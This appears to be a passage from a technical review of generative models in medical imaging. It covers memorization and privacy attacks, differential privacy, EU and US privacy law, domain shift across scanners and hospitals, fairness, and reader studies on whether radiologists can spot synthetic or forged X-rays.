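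Researchers group deliberate attacks by what they reveal. Membership inference reveals whether a person's scan was in the training data. If every patient in the data had HIV, this discloses the person's diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs sensitive information from a model's outputs or internal calculations, and data extraction recovers training images. A copy detector can help prevent extraction from a shared set of images, but a model that passes a copy audit can still be vulnerable to membership inference.

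An attack's average success rate can understate the risk to particular patients. According to Physics World, Moritz Knolle and colleagues attacked medical AI models built on seven kinds of patient data, including 377,110 chest X-rays, to measure the risk to each patient individually. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said. For example, an attack could succeed for 1% of patients overall but for nearly everyone with a rare implant.

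### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove copies before sharing the images. How well this works depends on how many novel images the hospital is willing to discard along with them. If a filter rejects a fraction $\rho$ of novel images, the generator has to produce $1/(1-\rho)$ of them for each one kept. When LCMem is set to reject 90% of novel images, it catches between 92% and 99.7% of degraded copies on four of the five data sets, but the generator has to produce ten novel images for each one kept. The images that pass such a strict filter are the ones least like any real patient's, so they may also be less representative.

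Filtering doesn't protect a model the hospital releases, because users can skip the filter. To get around this, Dar and colleagues describe filtering one model's images and training a second model on those that remain. The second model isn't trained on real scans, but its images may be worse, and experiments by He suggest that they would lose rare findings, among other things.

Smaller models copy less, so *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a generator kept to about 39 million parameters. But Dombrowski and Kainz found that small models avoided copying mainly because they lost rare features. On 1,770 chest X-rays, their largest model, with 114 million parameters, copied the marked patient 5 times and had an FID of 32.7 (lower is better). The smallest produced no copies, but its FID was 43.6.

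Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them:

$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} w_k$$

Here $w_k$ are the weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is its number of scans and $N$ is the total. Training this way keeps each hospital's scans on site, but the finished model can still memorize them. Pooling more patients may reduce copying, although Dar and colleagues warn that the risk may vary with how many scans each hospital contributes.

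Only differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one patient and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one patient hardly changes the model, so the model can't reveal much about that patient. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has a 1% chance without the patient's data can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 times the original chance, so the formula rules out little.

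The usual method of differentially private training limits how far each example can move the network's weights at every step, then adds random noise to the combined update. Developers often count each image as a separate example. In that case, a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per image weakens to $4\varepsilon$ for a patient with four images, which is about the average in Dar's X-ray collection.

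The noise makes the generated images worse. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022), Dockhorn and colleagues found that FID for small images of handwritten digits rose from about 5 at $\varepsilon = 10$ to 23 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 62 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Starting from a model trained on public photographs helps. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), Ghalebikesabi and colleagues adapted such a model to small images of lymph node tissue. A classifier trained on its synthetic images was 91.1% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the best classifier trained on real ones.

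This result lost five points with $\varepsilon = 10$, which is a weak privacy guarantee. That loss might be acceptable for a strong one. Dombrowski and Kainz add that nobody has yet shown the approach to work at scale on high-resolution images. Differential privacy also can't resolve the conflict over rare patients, because a model that must come out nearly the same with or without any one person can't learn a feature that only that person has.

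### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them using means that are reasonably likely to be used. A synthetic scan that matches no real patient therefore falls outside the regulation. Even without a name, a recognizable copy of a real patient's scan probably counts as health data, which gets extra protection.

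The GDPR has no special category for model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary use, is insignificant. A developer would struggle to show this for a model that reproduces a third of its training X-rays in one batch.

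Whether a copied scan counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data stripped of names can be personal for an organization that can identify the people but not for one that can't. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Under this approach, a copied scan could be personal data for the hospital that has the original but not for a researcher with no way to trace it to the patient.

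The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors. Patient data is exempt from its privacy rule if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or if the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, and knows of no way to identify someone from the rest. The list includes full-face photographs and "comparable images", but doesn't specify whether a brain MRI or a chest X-ray is one. It doesn't include synthetic images or model weights either, and Scardace and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that HIPAA gives limited guidance on memorization.

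US and EU law can therefore treat the same model differently. A US hospital that removes the listed identifiers from its scans can generally train a generator on them and release it, even if the generator copies the scans. In the EU, removing names usually isn't enough to make scans anonymous, so a hospital would still need evidence that nobody could recover a patient's data from the model.

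## Tests across hospitals, scanners and patient groups

A generator that a hospital can lawfully share may still fail on other hospitals' patients because of domain shift. Such failures are easy to miss because generators tend to produce sharp, plausible images even from unfamiliar scans.

### What changes between hospitals

| Source of shift | What changes | How it can disturb a generator |
|---|---|---|
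| Scanner maker | Raw-data format and built-in filters | The model misreads the data or leaves artefacts in the image |
| MRI field strength | Noise, and the contrast between tissues | A model trained on strong magnets may turn a weaker magnet's noise into false texture |
| CT dose | Noise, which doubles at a quarter of the dose | A denoiser trained on noisy scans may smooth away small lesions in cleaner ones |
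| Protocol | Slice thickness, timing, the amount of data skipped | The model fills in missing detail from its training images |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, alignment, intensity scale | A number that meant one tissue in training now means another |
| Disease rate | How common each finding is | The model adds or removes findings to match its training data |
| Age | Normal anatomy | The model redraws normal ageing or treats it as disease |
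| Ethnicity | Skin colour in photographs, and often which hospitals and referrals supply the data | The model draws lesions as they look in the majority group |

Preprocessing errors can be large. CT intensities are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), where air is −1,000 and water is 0. If a hospital trains a model on scans rescaled so that −1,000 to 3,000 HU becomes −1 to 1, water has a value of −0.5. If a second hospital rescales −1,000 to 1,000 HU to −1 to 1 instead, water has a value of 0, which corresponded to 1,000 HU in training. The model therefore treats the second hospital's soft tissue as dense bone.

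The 2020 fastMRI challenge, a contest to reconstruct brain MRI from a fraction of the usual data, shows how a scanner setting can lead to a wrong image. MRI scanners normally sample each line of raw data more finely than the final image requires. This frequency oversampling produces a picture wider than the head, and software later crops the margins. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that Siemens and Philips scanners saved the extra samples, but the GE scanner removed them automatically. The contestants had trained their networks only on Siemens data.

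A fast scan skips most of the lines, so shifted copies of the head overlap and the network has to separate them. The GE data had a different shape from every training scan, which probably explains why several networks did poorly on it and left overlapping copies in some images. Such a copy can hide a lesion or look like one. Muckley and colleagues had found that the missing samples lowered SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 when nobody adjusted the model for them, even though the GE scanner was working normally.

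Several sources of shift usually occur together. A children's hospital, for example, has younger patients with different diseases and uses lower X-ray doses, so if a model fails there, researchers cannot tell from the failure alone which difference caused it.

### Training at some hospitals and testing at others

Researchers often pool all their scans and set some aside at random for testing. This hides domain shift, because every scanner in the test also supplied training scans. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, and 90% of patients at the first have a disease but only 10% at the second. A model that recognizes only the scanner can call every scan from the first hospital diseased and every one from the second healthy. It will be right 90% of the time on a random test set but useless at a third hospital. A reconstruction model could use the same clue to fill gaps with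 anatomy typical of that scanner's patients.

A better test keeps whole hospitals out of training and compares the model's results there with those of a model trained at the test hospital. Without the local model, researchers can't separate the effect of domain shift from the difficulty of the scans. Suppose a model's SSIM is 0.95 at the hospitals where it was trained and 0.90 at a new hospital, where a locally trained model reaches 0.91. Domain shift then explains only 0.01 of the 0.05 drop.

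Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found that their reconstruction methods scored higher on brains than on knees, even after training or tuning on knees. Models trained on knees still did worse on brains than models trained on brains. Comparing a knee model's scores on the two body parts would miss this loss and make the move to brains look like an improvement.

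The number of outside hospitals also matters. A thousand scans from one hospital can show precisely how well a model performs there, but little about how it will perform at another. Researchers can see how much results vary by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing the model on it. They also need to report results separately for each patient group, because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a small group. If a model is right for 95% of a group that makes up 90% of patients, but for only 60% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 91.5%.

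### MRI reconstruction on unfamiliar scanners

The fastMRI organizers gave teams thousands of Siemens brain scans from NYU Langone Health to train on. In the main tracks, the teams reconstructed other Siemens scans from a quarter or an eighth of the raw data. In the Transfer track, they reconstructed 211 GE and 118 Philips scans from a quarter of the data. The GE scans also came from NYU, so they tested a change of scanner maker within the same hospital system. The Philips scans came from volunteers at other sites.

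AIRS Medical, a South Korean company, won every track. The table compares its average SSIM on Siemens scans with its average in the Transfer track, both for images reconstructed from a quarter of the data.

| Type of scan | Siemens | GE and Philips |
|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 0.967 | 0.902 |
| T1-weighted, after a contrast agent | 0.969 | 0.960 |
| T2-weighted | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| FLAIR | 0.930 | 0.910 |
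| All | 0.964 | 0.940 |

The loss on T1-weighted scans was much larger than the overall loss of 0.024, and two other finalists did better than AIRS on them. The winner's weakest results also fell by more than the overall figure. On Siemens scans, 97.5% of its results were above 0.914, but in the Transfer track 97.5% were above only 0.802. Some of the decline may have occurred because the scans were harder, which the contest couldn't rule out because it had no models trained on GE or Philips data for comparison. Scan names could also mislead, because GE's FLAIR scans were T1-based while the other two makers' were T2-based.

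SSIM can also exaggerate a problem. In one team's images, the air around the head was almost perfectly black, which lowered SSIM by about 0.3 because the reference images had noise there. The difference had no clinical importance, but a scanner that produces less background noise could affect scores in the same way.

Six radiologists compared the finalists' images from six patients in each track. They rated artefacts from 1 (best) to 4, where 3 meant that diagnostic quality suffered. In the Transfer track, AIRS averaged 1.42, while the third-placed team averaged 3.08. Several radiologists said that none of the images in this track, or of those reconstructed from an eighth of the data, would be acceptable. One Transfer image contained a false groove or blood vessel in the brain. Muckley and colleagues also found invented structures in reconstructions of Siemens scans, so domain shift was not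 the only cause. The affected images had high SSIM scores.

Darestani and colleagues tested whether domain shift affects trained networks more than methods that need no training images. They compared two trained networks, a U-Net and VarNet, with a classical method and ConvDecoder. The classical method searches for an image that fits the scan data and can be built from few wavelets, while ConvDecoder fits a new network to each scan. Researchers still have to tune a few settings for these last two methods, but neither is trained on knee images.

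All four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM when the team moved them from fastMRI knees to 18 knee scans from Stanford. The Stanford slices were noisier because they were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. The untrained methods lost as much as the trained ones, so the extra noise may explain most of the decline. When the team compared brains and knees, it controlled for difficulty by including methods trained or tuned on the test anatomy. The losses were again similar. The methods that performed best on the original data generally remained best on the new data.

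This is good evidence that classical methods are not automatically safer on a new scanner. However, VarNet performed particularly badly on the Stanford scans until the researchers adjusted the resolution of the data, so a hospital would first have to notice the mismatch. Methods with similar scores can also make different errors. On some brain images, the U-Net and VarNet trained on knees left overlapping copies of the anatomy, while ConvDecoder was more stable.

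In a separate test on 22 knee images with real abnormalities, VarNet reproduced the abnormal regions most accurately and the classical method least accurately. This shows that a hospital could lose accuracy on abnormalities by avoiding trained networks altogether, although the test did not involve a new scanner.

### Diffusion models with different measurements

The networks in these MRI tests learned to turn a particular kind of incomplete scan into an image. A diffusion model can instead learn from complete images alone, and a program can combine it with the measurement during sampling. In one common approach, the program estimates the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ at each step and then corrects the current noisy image $x_t$:

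$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \eta \nabla_{x_t} \lVert A\hat{x}_0 - y \rVert^2$$

$A$ and $y$ again stand for the scanner and its measurement, and $\eta$ controls the size of the correction. A hospital that takes fewer X-ray views can in principle change $A$ and keep the same diffusion model.

In *DM4CT*, Shi, Pelt and Batenburg (2026) tested ten diffusion methods for CT reconstruction. They trained the models on nine patients and tested them on a tenth, with different numbers of views and simulated noise. The table shows PSNR in decibels for some of the methods.

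| Method | 40 views, no noise | 20 views, mild noise | 80 views, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection (classical) | 26.98 | 9.89 | 12.78 |
| SIRT (classical) | 30.40 | 26.23 | 24.48 |
| SwinIR (supervised network) | 32.45 | 29.92 | 30.37 |
| ReSample (diffusion) | 32.03 | 27.92 | 28.67 |
| DDS (diffusion) | 31.43 | 20.12 | 19.41 |

ReSample beat both classical methods in all three settings but never beat SwinIR. DDS did well without noise but did badly once noise was added, because it assumes that every X-ray measurement is equally noisy. In CT, the variance of a measurement after the standard log transformation is roughly $e^{p}/I_0$, where $I_0$ is the number of photons sent along a ray and $p$ measures how strongly the body absorbs them. A ray with $p = 5$ therefore has about 55 times the variance of one with $p = 1$. When Shi and colleagues simulated noise of similar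 overall severity that fitted the assumption, DDS recovered fine detail again. The patient and the diffusion model were the same, so the wrong assumption about the noise caused the failure.

The team tested how models handle unfamiliar structure by training them on one rock and reconstructing another of slightly different composition, scanned in the same way. With 200 views, the best diffusion method reached 28.43 decibels, barely above SIRT's 28.16 and far below SwinIR's 33.75. Some diffusion methods distorted the rock's shape, and one added unnatural pores. Rocks are only a rough substitute for patients, but a model trained on one group of patients could similarly impose that group's anatomy on another.

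Changing $A$ wasn't always enough when the number of views changed. On the rock, the score of a diffusion method called DPS fell from 27.52 decibels with 200 views to 16.47 with 100, while the scores of several other methods hardly changed. DPS uses the correction in the formula, and a separate experiment showed that its images break down if $\eta$ is too large. A hospital might therefore have to retune DPS whenever it changes the scanning protocol.

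A mismatch in intensity scales was easier to fix. The researchers had raw CT measurements without the calibration needed to match the training images, so they estimated a linear conversion from the brightness of background and bone. With 40 views, the best diffusion method then reached 29.12 decibels, compared with 23.11 for SIRT.

DM4CT covers changes in noise, sampling and structure, but it didn't compare scanners, and its main medical test used only one patient. Shi and colleagues describe transfer between scanners and protocols as an open question.

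### Synthetic CT for radiotherapy

Researchers have tested conversion to CT for radiotherapy at more hospitals. Models can make this "synthetic CT" from an MRI, or from the daily cone-beam CT to help doctors adjust treatment as the patient's body changes.

Thummerer, van der Bijl and colleagues assembled brain and pelvis CTs from three Dutch centres, aligned with MRI or cone-beam CT, for the 2023 SynthRAD challenge (*SynthRAD2023 Grand Challenge dataset*, 2023). The 2025 challenge used 2,362 pairs of scans of the head and neck, chest and abdomen from five centres in the Netherlands and Germany. Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues report the results in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026).

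The organizers planned a treatment on each real CT, then recalculated its dose on the synthetic one. For every point $r$ on the synthetic CT that received a meaningful dose, they searched the real CT for the best match:

$$\gamma(r) = \min_{r'} \sqrt{\frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert^2}{(2\text{ mm})^2} + \frac{(D_{\text{syn}}(r) - D_{\text{real}}(r'))^2}{(2\%)^2}}$$

A point passes if $\gamma$ is at most 1. A best match 1 mm away with a dose difference of 1% gives 0.71 and passes, while one 2 mm away with the same difference gives 1.12 and fails. The table shows average image errors and pass rates for the best- and worst-ranked entries, with a "body" made entirely of water for comparison.

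| Task and method | Image error (HU) | Photon pass rate | Proton pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI to CT, winner | 64.8 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| MRI to CT, last of 12 | 145.8 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| MRI to CT, all water | 309.3 | 78.1% | 59.6% |
| Cone-beam CT to CT, winner | 48.3 | 99.3% | 88.6% |
| Cone-beam CT to CT, last of 13 | 153.9 | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Cone-beam CT to CT, all water | 309.0 | 76.4% | 59.1% |

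The last-placed MRI entry had less than half the image error of the water body but a lower proton pass rate. Image error is averaged over the body, while dose depends on the errors along each beam. If a synthetic CT is alternately 60 HU too high and too low, the errors largely cancel along the beam. If it is 60 HU too high everywhere, soft tissue appears roughly 6% denser, and planning software would calculate that a proton beam stops about 6 mm short of the 10 cm it actually reaches. Protons deposit much of their dose near where they stop, so a uniform error matters more for them than for the X-rays (photons) used in most radiotherapy.

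The 2023 challenge found almost no correlation between image similarity and dose accuracy. In 2025, the rank correlation between image error and the photon pass rate was −0.50 for MRI and −0.81 for cone-beam CT, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher pass rate. For both, image error had almost no correlation with errors in the total dose to the tumour and nearby organs, which doctors use to judge a plan.

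For MRI conversion in the chest and abdomen, dose accuracy differed significantly between centres, even though image similarity didn't. In the abdomen, proton pass rates differed significantly among all three contributing centres. In the head and neck, one centre was worse than the other two on both image similarity and dose accuracy. For cone-beam CT, median proton pass rates ranged from about 80% for the abdomen at one centre to 90% for the head and neck at another.

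Rogowski and colleagues could not identify the causes, because the centres differed in protocols, image quality and patients. Incomplete information on age, sex and tumour type also prevented a proper comparison of patient groups. The organizers don't describe keeping any centre out of training, so these figures show variation among known hospitals and may overstate performance at a new one. On the other hand, imperfect alignment between the paired scans probably added errors, and the proton plans lacked the safety margins that planners can add for uncertainty.

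Models based on diffusion or flow matching generally had lower and more variable photon pass rates than GANs and ordinary convolutional networks. Their greater complexity brought no visible benefit, though three such entries per task are too few to be strong evidence against the whole approach.

Training on scans from several centres may help. *3D Unsupervised deep learning method for magnetic resonance imaging-to-computed tomography synthesis* reports that, after such training, prostate MRI scans were converted to CT accurately across centres, despite a wide range of MRI field strengths. The same group achieved a 98.5% photon pass rate for prostate scans in the 2023 challenge. But good results at hospitals that supplied training scans are weaker evidence of how well a model would work at a hospital that supplied none.

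### Can generators make other models fairer?

Researchers can also use generators to prepare a diagnostic model for patients who are rare in its training data. If only 20 of 1,000 photographs of a skin cancer show dark skin, researchers can add synthetic photographs of the cancer on dark skin to balance the groups, as they can with diagnoses. A generator can also vary the lesion's shape and position, and it can learn about skin from photographs that have no diagnosis attached.

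Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to generate extra examples of under-represented conditions and patient groups. They tested this on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, according to the study's 2023 preprint, and concluded that it improved fairness under distribution shift. Because they tested several types of image, the benefit is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one data set.

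The strongest objection is that the groups that most need synthetic images have the fewest real ones for a generator to learn from. Dombrowski and Kainz found that generators tend to lose or copy rare features. A generator may also transfer a lesion from light skin to dark skin without changing its colour correctly, which would teach a classifier the wrong appearance. A fairness score can also improve without any group receiving better diagnoses. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 75% in one group and stays at 70% in another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5.

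Fairness at one hospital may not carry over to the next either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined classifiers that used signs of patients' demographic group as shortcuts. Discouraging the shortcuts reduced unfairness on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data that differed from it. The study concerned classifiers rather than synthetic images, so it doesn't refute Ktena's result, but it does mean that a hospital should check any promised fairness gain on its own patients. In the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, adding synthetic images brought no consistent improvement.

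### Making scanners look alike

Scanner harmonization is meant to remove the differences between machines while preserving the differences between patients. It can be a simple correction to the brightness of each hospital's scans, or an image-to-image model that redraws scans from one machine in the style of another. Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*, mention harmonization among the uses of GANs. They studied a related task, removing the effects of patients' movement, and found that limited generalizability and the risk of visual distortions remain major problems.

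Hospitals with different scanners often also have different proportions of ill patients, so harmonizing their measurements can hide disease. Suppose a measurement is 100 in healthy people and 80 in people with a disease, and a classifier flags anything below 90. Hospital A screens the public, and 10% of its patients are ill, so its average is 98. Hospital B is a specialist clinic where 80% are ill, and its scanner reads 5 units too high. Its healthy patients measure 105 and its ill patients 85, for an average of 89. Matching the two averages means adding 9 to every measurement from B, although the correct adjustment is to subtract 5. B's ill patients now measure 94, so the classifier misses all of them, whereas it flagged them all before harmonization.

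A generator that matches whole distributions of images can make the same mistake by redrawing the diseased tissue, as CycleGAN did in Cohen's experiments.

Scanning the same people on both machines would avoid the error, because any consistent difference would then come from the scanners. If that is too expensive, researchers can estimate the correction from healthy people of similar age at each hospital. In the example, these groups give values of 105 and 100, so the adjustment is −5, which is correct.

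Researchers need to measure how well doctors or software detect the disease before and after harmonization, using patients whose diagnosis doesn't depend on the altered images. Checking that software can no longer identify which scanner produced an image isn't enough, because it can also guess the hospital from the disease. In the example, with equal numbers of patients from each hospital, guessing B for every ill patient and A for every healthy one would be right 85% of the time, even if the scanners were identical. A harmonization method could reduce that figure to 50% only by hiding the disease.

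## Studies with radiologists as readers

To learn whether doctors can still find disease in a harmonized scan or any other generated image, researchers need a reader study, in which radiologists interpret or judge images under controlled conditions. Some reader studies test whether radiologists can tell generated images from real ones. Others test whether they reach the same diagnosis from a generated image as from a real scan. The first kind of study can't replace the second, because an image can look entirely real and still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

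### Telling generated images from real ones

In March 2026, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published a large test of how realistic synthetic X-rays look to radiologists. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries took part and that half of the 264 X-rays were synthetic. The study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, describes three phases. The radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated 77 of them. When the researchers then asked if anything had seemed unusual, 7 of the 17 (41%) said some images were AI-generated. After learning the purpose of the study, the radiologists sorted the X-rays into real and generated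 with an average accuracy of 75%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, they averaged 70%.

The 41% is the share of radiologists who reported at least one fake. Each had 77 chances to notice one, and 10 of the 17 reported none. That phase is also the closest to hospital work, where nobody expects a fake. The 75% comes from radiologists who were looking for fakes, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but musculoskeletal radiologists did better than other specialists, possibly because bones gave the best clues. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists overly smooth bones as the most common sign, followed by uniform grain.

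Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams tested more types of image in a study that *Clinical Radiology* published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that 182 radiologists judged 20 generated images and 10 real ones. They correctly classified 91% of X-rays, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRIs and 70% of CTs. CTs and MRIs may have been harder to classify because radiologists normally scroll through a stack of slices, and a single slice can't reveal a mismatch with its neighbours.

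The order of the four types is uncertain, however. AuntMinnie describes the differences as not statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. With only 30 images, a few unusual ones can also change the result for a whole type. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, which 24%, 43% and 59% of readers identified as fake. The 182 readers give a clear measure of how hard these particular images were, but not of how hard CTs are in general. The test also provides little evidence about synthetic disease, because the generator had trained on 20 to 30 images of each type, nearly all of normal anatomy, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*.

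Images from newer generators are harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google to generate 1,280 chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. Half were generated from a text description alone. For the other half, the model also received a real, normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. Four radiologists judged the generated images mixed with 320 real ones.

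Studies need to report both the share of generated images that readers called generated and the share of real images that they wrongly called generated. The first figure alone can mislead, because a reader who calls every image real will miss every generated one, even if none of them looked real to that reader. A reader who guesses will, on average, have the same rate for both.

| Test | Generated images called generated | Real images called generated |
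|---|---|---|
| Tordjman and colleagues, GPT-4o X-rays | about 80% | about 30% |
| Cronshaw and Williams, mixed images | 75.0% | 16.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, text only | 56.1% | 7.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, added to a real X-ray | 34.0% | 7.6% |
| Pituitary tumour MRI | 19.3% | 16.7% |

The figures for Tordjman's study are approximate. Hall quotes the team as saying that one in five generated X-rays escaped detection. Since overall accuracy was 75% on equal numbers of real and generated X-rays, the radiologists must have called about 30% of the real ones fake. The last row comes from *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, in which two neuroradiologists called more than 80% of all the images real and did no better than chance. Wang's readers missed two-thirds of the generated X-rays that started from a real one, but they rarely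 called a real image fake, so they could still detect some difference.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SurgRFO*, generated X-rays of surgical patients with a sponge or piece of needle left inside. Two raters judged whether images were real and gave their confidence. Their confidence separated correct answers from mistakes with AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.50, little or no better than guessing.

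### What a convincing image doesn't prove

Radiologists who judge whether an image looks real compare it with what patients in general look like, so their judgment doesn't show whether the image is accurate for the particular patient being diagnosed. If a model turns the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia into one with clear lungs, the result may be indistinguishable from a real X-ray because many people do have clear lungs. A model that ignored its input and returned another patient's scan from its training set would pass every real-or-fake test, even though it would be useless for diagnosis and would breach the other patient's privacy.

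Failing the test doesn't prove much either. A denoised scan can look artificially smooth and still show every lesion.

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that Tordjman's radiologists were about 92% accurate in their diagnoses on both generated and real X-rays. A generated X-ray has no patient, so the correct diagnosis can only be the finding that the researchers requested. The accuracy on generated X-rays therefore shows that radiologists could recognize these findings, but not that the findings looked the way they do in patients. The RSNA press release describes the generated fractures as unusually clean and often limited to one side of the bone. A classifier trained on such fractures might miss messier ones.

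Some researchers ask radiologists to rate realism separately from other qualities. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists gave real brain scans and pseudo-healthy versions from several models separate scores for how real and how healthy they looked. Images from one diffusion method often fooled them, but those from a different method looked healthiest. A pseudo-healthy scan needs both qualities, so choosing a model by realism alone could favour one that leaves the disease in place.

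Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026) scored anatomy, disease and image quality separately in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*. General-purpose generators such as Stable Diffusion produced plausible-looking chest X-rays and brain MRIs that frequently misrepresented the anatomy or the disease. The team's own models scored better, but other researchers would need to confirm this result.

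High ratings can also depend on which images the raters see. In *Semantically Conditioned Diffusion Models for Cerebral DSA Synthesis*, Xu, Rügamer and colleagues (2026) generated 400 angiograms, which are X-ray images of the brain's arteries. A senior neuroradiologist screened them and kept 239 as suitable for assessment. Four doctors then gave those an average of about 3 out of 5. The neuroradiologist had rejected two in five images even though the model's FID was 15.27, far lower than the values the team quotes from earlier work on other angiography tasks. Anyone who used the generator without such screening would have the rejected images in their data set too.

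### Forged records

Tests of realism are more informative about forgery, because a forger only needs people to believe the image. Tordjman warns of fake fractures being used in lawsuits and of hackers inserting images into hospital records to change a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues point out that people could alter their own normal X-rays to show an illness, for an insurance claim or a disability certificate. Their study suggests that forgeries made from a real X-ray are the hardest to spot.

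Radiologists spotted fakes much better when they could compare them with real X-rays. Wang's team took the fakes that each reader had missed, among those built on real X-rays, and showed each one again beside a real X-ray of the same disease. Readers now identified 79% of the fakes from OpenAI's model and 84% of those from Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In ordinary practice, though, no one gives radiologists a matching real image or tells them that one of the two is fake.

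Asking radiologists to watch for forgeries would also produce far too many false alarms. If 10 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays were forged, readers with the overall rates from Wang's study (45.0% of fakes caught, 7.6% of real images flagged as fake) would catch four or five forgeries and wrongly flag about 7,600 real images. Software isn't a ready substitute, since GPT-4o was 85% accurate at recognizing X-rays it had generated itself but only about 76% accurate on the RoentGen set.

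Tordjman and colleagues therefore recommend invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures. A scanner or hospital system can compute a signature from the image data and a secret key when the technologist takes the image, and any later change to the data makes the signature invalid. Signatures don't help with old images that have none, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the image belongs to the right patient, but they are a much better defence than relying on doctors to spot fakes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes between errors in interpreting a real image and fabricated images. A second doctor can correct a misreading by looking at the image again, but will be deceived by a forged image just as the first doctor was.

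### How researchers compare diagnoses

If one group of radiologists reads standard scans and another reads generated versions, a difference in their results could come from the patients or the readers rather than the images. Paired reading reduces this problem by having each radiologist read both versions of every patient's scan, so each patient and reader serves as their own comparison.

Radiologists who read both versions of an image may remember the patient and repeat their first diagnosis, which makes the versions look more alike than they are. Researchers therefore leave a gap between the two readings, often several weeks, called a washout period. They also shuffle the patients and have half of the readings start with the new version, so that memory and practice don't favour one type of image.

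*Low-count whole-body PET with deep learning* compares standard PET scans with scans made from a quarter of the usual data and enhanced by a neural network. Three specialists read both versions for 50 patients without knowing which was which. Ten of the patients appeared twice, also without the readers' knowledge, so each specialist read 120 scans. The repeats measure how often a reader disagrees with their own earlier reading of the same image. Without that baseline, researchers could blame the enhancement for differences caused by the readers' own inconsistency.

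The PET researchers wanted to know whether enhanced scans were non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard scans by more than an acceptable amount. Researchers choose this amount, called the non-inferiority margin, before the study. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity, and readers find 90% of lesions on standard scans and 89% on enhanced ones. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +1 points, the enhanced scans pass, because even the worst plausible loss is under 5 points. In a smaller study, the interval might run from −9 to +7. The difference is still not statistically significant, but the enhanced scans fail because readers might miss 9 more lesions in every 100.

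Many papers report only the absence of a significant difference. In *Accelerating Brain MR Imaging With Multisequence and Convolutional Neural Networks*, for example, radiologists scored how clearly lesions stood out on one type of brain MRI. Full scans averaged 3.52, and four accelerated versions averaged between 3.38 and 3.46 (p = 0.71). This result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the scans are equivalent. Even a successful non-inferiority test allows some harm. With a margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity, a method could miss nearly 5 more lesions per 100 and still pass.

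Interchangeability is a stricter idea in one respect, because it concerns individual patients instead of averages. If one radiologist switches to the new images, do they still agree with a colleague who uses the standard ones as often as two colleagues on standard images agree with each other? The loss of agreement is

$$\gamma = p_{SS} - p_{SN}$$

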